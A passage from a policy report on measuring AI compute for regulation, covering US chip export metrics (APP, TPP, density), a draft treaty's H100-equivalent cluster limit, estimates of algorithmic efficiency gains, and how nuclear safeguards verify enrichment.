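In the guide's examples, an AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 gigahertz has a peak speed of 0.0052 teraflops and an APP of 0.00156 WT. A processor from the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, has a peak speed of 0.018 teraflops and an APP of 0.0163 WT. The weights make the Cray processor count for more than ten times as much as the Opteron, although it is only about 3.5 times as fast.

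APP also replaced CTP's graduated discounts with an all-or-nothing rule for networks. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 Opterons on the manufacturer's own network came to 1.6 WT, more than twice the licence limit of 0.75. The same number of processors in four-processor servers linked by Ethernet came to 0.006 WT, because exporters counted only the single fastest server. Systems linked by InfiniBand, another industry-standard network, had the same exemption.

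Officials based the rule partly on what they could still control. They noted that Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. The rule would be useless for AI because many training clusters link their servers with InfiniBand or Ethernet, and it would count 10,000 servers linked this way as one.

Officials also had to convert existing limits to the new scale. For several of the lesser ones, they found a chip at the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The old limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. The limits then rose as computers improved. An exporter pointed out in comments on a later rule that the main limit had gone from 0.75 to 29 WT by 2023 and was about to become 70. Export limits usually rise this way because there is little point in controlling what anyone can buy, but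 that reason doesn't apply to a limit meant to contain a fixed danger.

The guide also lists what an export rating has to be: easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. Since 1999 people had suggested alternatives, from counting processors to including the speed of memory and connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security objected that each raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

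### Total processing performance

A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is with shorter numbers, so officials needed another measure to restrict AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a separate control on advanced chips, with a limit of 4,800 "bits × TOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Exporters complained that nobody had defined an operation. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which one company could count as one operation and another as two.

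The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the idea and tightened the definition. From November 2023 the measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Total Processing Performance (TPP) rates a single chip by multiplying its operations per second by the bit length of those operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest product counts. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) remains in force for whole computers.

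The next table shows how much one operation counts under each formula compared with a 64-bit operation. It leaves out APP's separate weights for vector and other processors.

| Bit length | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The weights reflect regulators' fears as much as the hardware. In 2006 officials excluded short operations because counting them inflated the ratings of computers meant for scientific work. By 2022 AI models were being trained with short operations, so officials needed a measure that included them.

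TPP weights each operation in proportion to its bit length, so a chip that doubles its speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers keeps the same TPP. Its CTP would have gone up by two-thirds. Raw counts aren't adjusted for bit length. Reaching Executive Order 14110's cluster limit of 10^20 operations a second would take about 101,000 Nvidia H100s running in 16-bit, but only half as many in 8-bit.

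The correction is imperfect because the area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers scales roughly with the square of their bit length. A designer who gives up 16-bit arithmetic can therefore fit more than twice as many 8-bit multipliers into the same area, and the resulting chip can have a higher TPP than a general-purpose chip of the same size.

Bit length, the weight used in TPP, corrects only for how much work the circuits do, so it would also be a doubtful weight for the total operations in a training run. Suppose a treaty counted each 16-bit operation as one and each 8-bit operation as a half. A run of 2 × 10^25 8-bit operations would count the same as a run of 10^25 16-bit operations. But if an 8-bit operation contributes almost as much to training as a 16-bit one, the first run has had nearly twice the useful training, and an unweighted count would be more accurate.

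### Adding up a mixed cluster

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents. The table also includes the older A100, the H20 (which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers under the US limits) and a hypothetical 2026 chip that runs fastest with 4-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | H100-equivalents |
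|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Imaginary 2026 chip | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 2.53 |

The imaginary chip is ten times as fast as the H100 in raw operations, but two and a half times as fast after adjusting for its shorter numbers.

A laboratory that owns 8 H100s, 12 A100s and 20 H20s has 8 + 3.79 + 2.99, or about 14.8 H100-equivalents. Buying one of the imaginary chips would raise the total to 17.3. Calculating the total takes only a data sheet and an inventory, and the result doesn't depend on how the laboratory has used the chips.

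### What the total leaves out

An H20 has 15% of an H100's TPP, but it reads its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Memory speed matters when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, usually a word or part of one. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can produce at most about 48 pieces a second for a single user, and an H20 about 57. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, so the H100's faster arithmetic matters more. Even so, a regulator who relied on TPP would badly underrate the H20 for running models.

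Regulators knew from the start that one number was not enough. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Connection speed matters because training a large model requires many chips that exchange data constantly. But the rule let a manufacturer keep a chip's full processing speed, slow down its connections and sell it without a licence, as Nvidia did with versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market.

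The 2023 rule introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The National Law Review reports that the rule removed the test for connection speed, and the rule's own description of the new limits mentions only TPP and density. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in a reply to one exporter that it was keeping the old test. The limits for data-centre chips going to China were as follows.

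| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice and a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice and a 25-day review |

Including density makes it harder to avoid the limit by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia could cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but the second row would still cover them because each would keep the H100's density of about 19. Cutting it into ten would work, because each chip's TPP would be 1,582, too low for the second row. But the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows training.

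Density is the closest thing in chip controls to enrichment. It describes how concentrated the processing power is, and it stays the same however many chips a buyer owns. The effective kilogram multiplies quantity by concentration, but US officials kept the two as separate tests. That way they didn't have to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other, though the resulting table has many cutoffs.

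The H20 falls just outside all of them. Its TPP of 2,368 is slightly below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below 3.2. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send H20s to China, and applied the same requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its limit on arithmetic and added one on memory bandwidth. It replaced the presumption that it would refuse a licence for China with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H100 meets both conditions.

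### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that counts chips in H100-equivalents, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster exceeds the limit if its combined TPP is more than 253,184 (16 times the H100's 15,824) or its combined memory is more than 1,280 gigabytes (16 times the H100's 80). A networking test helps determine which chips belong to the same cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect ordinary computers or small research machines.

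The cluster limit is meant to make secret training slow. The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach that total. Anyone who stayed just below the cluster limit would have to keep an illegal run going for two years, with a good chance of being noticed. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find a cluster this small.

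The 730-day figure assumes that the chips run at full 16-bit speed throughout. In practice they spend much of their time waiting for data, which would lengthen the run. With 8-bit numbers, the run would take one year at full speed or two years at half speed. The cluster limit, which uses TPP, is the same for both formats. The training limit counts raw FLOP, so a run reaches it twice as fast in 8-bit.

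Because the draft limits total TPP, it doesn't become looser as chips improve. It would allow at most six of the imaginary 2026 chips. A limit of 16 chips of any kind would have allowed two and a half times as much processing power.

The memory test is much stricter than the TPP test for chips like the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory. Fourteen H20s hold 1,344 gigabytes, enough to form a covered cluster, although their combined TPP equals that of only 2.1 H100s. Under the TPP test alone, a laboratory could own 106 H20s without forming a covered cluster. The mixed cluster in the example above is under the TPP limit, at 14.8 H100 equivalents, but over the memory limit, since its H100s and H20s alone hold 2,560 gigabytes. Fourteen H20s would need about 15 years at full 16-bit speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the memory test adds little to the ban on large training runs. It makes more sense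 as a way to cover hardware that can run large models, or as a guard against chips whose TPP understates their capability.

### How well chips suit a weighted unit

Chips have a measurable property that training methods lack. Their speed and bit length are in the manufacturer's published specifications, and buyers would complain if the figures were wrong. According to the 2006 guide, exporters could usually calculate APP from public documents without running tests. But some chips have circuits that the user can rearrange after purchase, and their rating may depend on confidential information from the manufacturer. A company that designs chips for its own data centres may publish nothing. Manufacturers can also sell a computer with part of its speed locked and unlock it later for a fee. The guide's method was to rate the machine as shipped and recalculate after any upgrade, which works only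 if somebody reports the upgrade.

The reference is also easy to keep constant. An H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,824, and that value will stay the same even after H100s are no longer in use.

Adding up the performance of individual chips works well enough inside a small cluster. The old CTP discounts would count 16 processors with separate memories and fast links as 12.25, so a plain sum overstates them by about 30%. For 1,000 processors, the plain sum is nearly three times the discounted figure. Modern networks are much faster than those the discounts were made for, but a total for a large cluster still needs some test of how well the chips are connected. A national total is an even weaker measure of the capacity to train a large model, because a million H100-equivalents spread over thousands of offices can't train one the way the same chips can in a single data centre.

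TPP can't account for what the owner does with a chip. The same H100 can train a model, run one or forecast the weather, and it can switch between these tasks within minutes. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can verify how buyers use their chips and stop them combining weaker ones, but do not themselves provide the means to do either. The 2023 rule deals with use only indirectly, by exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres.

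New designs cause problems more slowly for chips than for training methods, but they have eventually undermined each earlier formula. CTP lasted almost 15 years before multimedia instructions and cheap clusters distorted it. APP still rates whole computers, but after 16 years officials needed a different measure for AI chips. TPP could fail in the same way if designers find a kind of computation that doesn't consist of multiplying and adding numbers of a stated length. The tests used alongside TPP have become outdated much faster. Since 2022, US officials have relied on connection speed, then density, then memory bandwidth, each time after chips appeared that the existing limits missed or underrated.

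## Can algorithmic efficiency be given a weight?

Researchers can estimate how much compute better training methods save, but their estimates are too far apart to serve as weights in a treaty. Central estimates of the saving range from about 2 times to about 60 times a year. Part of the gap comes from noise in scarce data. The rest is harder to remove because the saving depends on the size of the training run and on the test used to compare methods. A training method therefore probably doesn't have a single weight the way uranium enriched to 5% does. Negotiators could still try a cruder approach, such as sorting methods into a few broad classes or measuring each developer's method on a small training run.

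### How researchers estimate the factor

To measure algorithmic efficiency, a researcher picks a level of performance, such as a test score, and compares how much training compute was needed to reach it with methods from different years. If the best method of 2020 needed 9 × 10^22 FLOP and the best method of 2022 needed 10^22 FLOP, the efficiency factor rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

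*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition, that of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 later models and found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute.

The measured gain in efficiency depends heavily on the performance level used for the comparison. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains why. If the level is easy, early models could reach it with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. An early method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard level, which makes the factor enormous. Hernandez and Brown thought the factor of 44 might strongly understate progress because it leaves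 out everything the old method could not do at any practical size.

Few models land on exactly the same level, so later researchers fitted one formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard scaling law for models that predict text:

L = L₀ + p / N^α + q / D^β

L is the test loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and p, q, α and β are constants fitted to data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

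They then added time by making N and D each grow by a fixed percentage per year after a reference date, even if the real numbers stay the same. A model from 2022 thus behaves like a larger model from 2020 trained on more text. Because compute depends on N × D, adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

The data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which people usually round to three.

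At that rate, the compute a developer needs would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned against taking this figure literally, since no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold reduction. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms and better training text, because both reduce the compute needed.

### From predicting text to passing tests

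Test loss is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous, and most benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two because models reach nearly full marks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that the score is an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty, with a model scoring 50% when the two are equal. They estimated the capabilities and difficulties from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

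To get from capability to efficiency, they used a straight line:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Capability is modelled as k ln(C) + b, where C is the training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from families of models that share a method and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, per year.

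Because k is in an exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. The Llama 2 models had a k of 0.20, which gave an efficiency gain of about 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models had a k of 0.12, which gave about 20 times a year. Including the statistical uncertainty in each family, the estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. A treaty weight from this method would depend on twelve models from one company.

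MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, used the simpler approach again. Scher compared models from March 2023 to September 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he noted the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through those models shows how fast the necessary compute fell.

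These lines ranged from 2× to about 30,000× per year, with a median of 16×. Their weighted average, using weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57×, which he rounded to a headline figure of 60×. Scher does not believe that figure himself and estimates 20× per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

A critic replied that the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable, and that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the high average. When Scher recalculated without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the objection about the two models but still thought the estimate was too high.

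In 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both of the earlier papers, reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, including improvements made after pre-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day.

### One run, five weights

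Suppose a treaty fixes a reference date, and two years later a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The next table shows the run's weighted compute under each estimate. The last column gives the results if the low or high end of the estimate's range held for both years. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some come from statistics and others from personal judgement.

| Estimate | Times a year | Weight after two years | Weighted compute | Range |
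|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 36 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 100 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Scher's own view, 2025 | 20 | 400 | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^29 |
| MIRI's headline, 2025 | 60 | 3,600 | 1.8 × 10^28 | none given |

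The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 400. Under a trigger of 10^26, the developer has no duties if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, but its weighted compute is almost twice the trigger at 6-fold and 180 times the trigger at 60-fold. By comparison, several of the effective kilogram's weights seem to be wrong by a factor of about three.

An error in a yearly rate also compounds. The rates of 3 and 60 give results that differ 20-fold after one year, 400-fold after two and 8,000-fold after three.

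*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses the same range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year and points out that falling compute needs also weaken limits on hardware. If two years of progress cut the compute needed for a given capability ninefold, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored could finish in 81 days a training job that would otherwise take 730. If progress cut it 3,600-fold, they would need less than five hours. Governments that chose the wrong rate would therefore misjudge which buildings matter as well as which training runs do.

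### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from measuring two different things. One is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, which Scher calls catch-up. The other is how much improved methods help a developer at the frontier go beyond it. Catch-up is probably faster because followers, unlike developers at the frontier, know that the capability can be achieved, may have read how, and can train on the leading model's output.

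Catch-up is also easier to measure, since it needs only release dates, scores and estimates of compute. Measuring frontier progress means working out what an old method would have achieved with an amount of compute that nobody used for it at the time.

A treaty could need either rate, depending on its purpose, and one weight can't serve both purposes. Negotiators need the catch-up rate if they want to catch every model as capable as some known dangerous one. If they want to catch the most capable new models, they need the frontier rate, since the catch-up rate would also include many imitations that were cheap to train.

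The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. In 2024, Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, whereas Scher used an index that includes recent tasks such as operating software tools. Almost nobody trained models for such tasks two years earlier, so old models do badly on them and progress appears fast. Developers may also train their models for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepts these limits and expects the makeup of the index to change as people find new uses for models. That is suitable for forecasting but would make the index a poor reference for a treaty.

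Data causes more disagreement. Anson Ho writes in his essay for Epoch AI that he thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to training examples that other models write. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because part of the compute behind them went into another model. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. That is a good argument for catch-up, and public information often doesn't show whether a model is distilled.

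The formulas also rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result, and according to Anson Ho's essay, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of between 3 and 4 each year, but they measure different things. One is the 2024 estimate for predicting text. Another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third comes from falling prices for the use of finished models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Their agreement shows that a several-fold yearly gain is plausible, but it is weak support for any particular number.

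### The same method at different sizes

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, and small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

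The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of test loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

A little algebra shows why. For both designs, the loss above its minimum falls as a power of compute:

loss above the minimum = a / C^α

Here a and α are constants for each method, and a larger α means that the method gains more from extra compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the old method needs gives the efficiency factor:

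A = constant × C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

C is the new method's compute. If both methods have the same α, the exponent is zero and A is constant. If the new method has the larger α, A rises with C.

Suppose a new method has an α 1.25 times that of the old one and an efficiency factor of 10 at 10^18 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the factor by about 1.8, so it reaches 100 at 10^22 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^26. If a treaty gave this method a weight of 10, the weight would be right for a student project at 10^18 FLOP but 100 times too low for a frontier model at 10^26.

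Not every improvement saves a larger share of compute as models grow. When Gundlach and colleagues removed a bundle of later refinements from a modern Transformer, its α hardly changed. Most of these refinements saved less than half the compute each. Apart from the Transformer itself, the only change whose savings grew with size was a new rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more text.

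The team extended their curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total saving since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as only 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20-fold. The weight given to the same eleven years of research would therefore depend on the size of the run.

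The choice of reference can even determine whether efficiency appears to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains ever larger "mixture of experts" models. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because they are always about twice as efficient as one.

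The large numbers are uncertain. Anson Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated to runs more than 100,000 times larger. Slightly better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence against a single multiplier conclusive, which is too strong for the totals. But the rise from 7.9 to 29 needs much less extrapolation and is enough by itself to rule out one constant weight for the switch to Transformers.

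*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests a reason the gains favour large runs. Compute budgets were growing fast, so researchers may have looked for methods that would work well at larger sizes. If so, a treaty that held compute down would push researchers towards methods that work well in small runs. The treaty itself would then make weights based on the earlier period unreliable.

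Scale dependence matters less for a trigger than for a running total, because a trigger requires the factor only at the point where the duty begins. The imaginary method above reaches an effective 10^26 FLOP with about 4 × 10^23 actual operations, where its factor is about 250. Negotiators could write down that one figure and ignore the rest of the curve. But they would have to know the factor at 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and so far researchers have measured it only in far smaller runs.

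### Gains from outside the training run

Distillation can inflate the factor. In an example from Anson Ho, DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability but needed only 3% of BERT's training compute, so each operation in DistilBERT's training run would get a weight of more than 30.

A treaty could instead add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's. But if a developer distilled a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into twenty small ones, each would count as 10^26 FLOP or more, including any too weak to worry about. Adding only a share of the larger model's compute would require another weight for how much of the larger model's ability each small model inherited.

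Training data written by another model raises a milder form of the same difficulty. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, which works if the developer generates the data itself but much less well if the developer buys or downloads it.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring techniques that improve a finished model by their "compute-equivalent gain", meaning how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. According to Anson Ho's essay, their estimates for single techniques were usually between 5 and 30 times. Ho and Berg later estimated a gain of about 10 times on science and mathematics tests for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3 times a year for all such improvements together, without explaining how it reached that figure.

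Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the separate gains from changes to pre-training overstates their combined effect. For the changes they tested, multiplying gave 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. If techniques for finished models overlap in a similar way, three of them worth 5 times each would be worth well under 125 times together.

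Some of the compute a developer appears to save in training can also shift to the user, as extra work each time the model is used. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, one-eleventh as much as Qwen2.5-72B, and did better on the tests, but it wrote about seven times as much text to complete them.

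Scher considers this a minor issue for safety, because even a long answer is cheap compared with what a criminal might spend. He mentions a study in which models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic thinks the cost of running a model does matter for the hardest tasks models can do today. Both may be right, since a hostile state and a lone hacker have very different budgets. A training weight can't reflect the budget of whoever ends up using the model.

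MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit for further training of an existing model, rather than weighting it against pre-training. It would prohibit further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a complete training run. A separate limit is easier to agree on than a weight, because nobody has to decide how many operations of pre-training one operation of fine-tuning is worth.

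### Coarse classes of method

Export officials gave supercomputers a weight of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a feature of their design. Negotiators could weight training methods the same way, for example by giving ordinary Transformers a weight of 1 and mixtures of experts a weight of 2, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues take from other research.

The history of the field gives this approach some support. In one reconstruction, the switch to Transformers and the new balance between parameters and training text account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If progress comes mainly from rare, large changes, a short list of them could capture most of it, and negotiators could ignore the many small refinements.

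If models were classed by architecture, nearly all modern ones would fall into the same one or two classes. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, the methods behind GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Yet Anson Ho points out that their designs are not very different. The explanation may be better data, larger scale or an overestimated rate, but an inspector would not find it by reading a description of the architecture. Useful classes would also have to cover data, with at least a separate class for models trained on other models' output.

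The list would also need to state the range of sizes each weight covers and include a rule for unlisted methods. A cautious rule would give an unlisted method a high weight until its developer showed it deserved a lower one. This would give developers a reason to submit new methods for testing, which they would not have if unlisted methods had a weight of 1.

MIRI's draft would put training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring, and MIRI expects the monitors to work from a simple "whitelist" of algorithms that existed before the agreement. Developers could use any listed algorithm at full size, but none that came later. In effect, the whitelist gives old methods a weight of 1 and puts new ones over the limit at any size.

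This works in theory because the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Without that restriction, the list would be out of date within a year or two, and developers would have to use increasingly obsolete methods or leave the treaty. A state that wants AI development to continue under supervision could not accept such a list, and would again have to give each new method a weight.

### A small reference run

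The other possibility is to measure each method directly. Before a large run, the developer would train a small model with the same design, procedure and data, and compare it with a small model trained by the treaty's reference method. The weight would be the ratio of the compute the two methods need to reach the same performance. Unlike a table of yearly factors, this would distinguish between two developers who use different methods in the same year.

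At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so a developer planning to spend millions could easily afford several.

Size is again the main obstacle. The imaginary method has a factor of 10 at 10^18 FLOP, so if the trigger is 10^26 FLOP, a reference run at 10^18 FLOP would put the raw threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The correct threshold is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the developer could use about 25 times that amount before any duty applied.

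Training several small models of different sizes would help, because they would show how the factor grows with compute. Even then, a small error in the estimated growth rate matters more as compute increases. If the true factor grows as C^0.25 and the tests suggest C^0.20, the weight is too low by about a fifth after a hundredfold increase in compute, and by half after a millionfold increase. Reference runs would therefore have to be within a few orders of magnitude of the trigger to be of much use.

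Some improvements barely help small models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than older ones in small runs but better in large ones. Anson Ho observes that training a model to reason would probably have been wasted effort at the size of GPT-2, but it became very important for models as large as GPT-4. A small reference run would give such a technique a weight of about 1.

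The comparison also needs a fair test. Test loss depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text, so a developer whose data are mostly computer code would look inefficient on a test made of Wikipedia articles. Test loss also depends on the settings of the training procedure. Gundlach and colleagues mention a procedure that researchers had long thought much worse than its main alternative, until one team found settings that nearly closed the gap. A developer that wants a low weight would have an incentive not to look for good settings.

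These errors mostly run in one direction, towards a weight that is too low. A treaty could allow for that by using a reference run only to raise a developer's count and never to lower it:

duty applies when C × max(1, A) ≥ T

A developer that deliberately did badly on the reference run would get a weight of 1 and face the ordinary threshold on raw compute. A developer whose small model was nine times as efficient as the reference would reach that threshold with a ninth of the compute. The rule would miss methods whose advantage appears only in large runs, but it would catch some efficient methods that a plain count of compute would miss.

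## Could inspectors check a weighted compute figure?

With today's methods, inspectors could put an upper limit on the raw operations in a training run, but they could not confirm a weight for its algorithms. Effective kilograms are far easier to check because mass and enrichment are physical properties of the material. The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets the agency independently measure all safeguarded material, watch operators take samples, obtain duplicates of those samples, and arrange to use its own instruments.

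### Measuring mass and enrichment

To work out the effective kilograms in a container of reactor fuel, an inspector needs the mass of the contents, the share of that mass that is uranium, and the enrichment. Scales give the mass, and chemical analysis of a sample gives the uranium content. The agency relies mainly on two techniques to measure the enrichment.

In mass spectrometry, a laboratory turns part of a sample into charged atoms, separates them by mass and compares the amounts of uranium-235 and uranium-238. Gamma spectrometry measures the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off at about 186 kiloelectronvolts. If the material is thick enough, their intensity at the detector depends on the enrichment, not on the total amount of uranium. An inspector can measure them through the wall of a closed container and get a result on the spot, but has to correct for the thickness of the wall, and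 the result is less exact than one from mass spectrometry.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the accuracy that an ordinary plant laboratory or inspection should reach. The values are standard deviations, so about two-thirds of measurements should fall within the listed percentage of the true value. Weighing is the easiest step, with an uncertainty of 0.03% for items up to 20 kg on an electronic balance and 0.07% for loads of several tonnes on a platform scale. Chemical analysis of pure uranium compounds can also reach 0.07%.

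Errors in enrichment count double because the unit squares it. For small errors,

relative error in ekg ≈ relative error in mass + 2 × relative error in enrichment

A tonne of uranium at 4% is 1.6 ekg. If the instrument reads 1% too high, at 4.04%, the result is 1.632 ekg, which is 2% too high. The next table doubles the agency's target values for LEU in the same way.

| Technique | Uncertainty in enrichment | Effect on ekg |
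|---|---|---|
| Mass spectrometry in a laboratory | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| Gamma rays, cooled germanium detector, oxide in a thin-walled container | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| The same detector, uranium hexafluoride behind 12.5 mm of iron | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Gamma rays, hand-held detector, uranium hexafluoride behind 12.5 mm of iron | 6.7% | 13.4% |

For a batch of fuel pellets, combining the laboratory figure with the errors in mass and uranium content gives a total uncertainty of about 0.3%. The uncertainty is much larger for uneven material. Two samples from the same drum of dirty scrap can differ by 10% in both uranium content and enrichment, which puts the effective kilograms off by about 20% even before instrument error is included. Gamma readings of depleted uranium can be off by 20%, but this rarely matters because all uranium enriched to 0.5% or less is given the same weight per kilogram.

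The target values are based on actual measurements. For more than 30 years the agency has kept a database that pairs operators' declarations with inspectors' later measurements, and its analysts estimate the errors from the differences. AI regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no comparable record.

### Counting the operations in a training run

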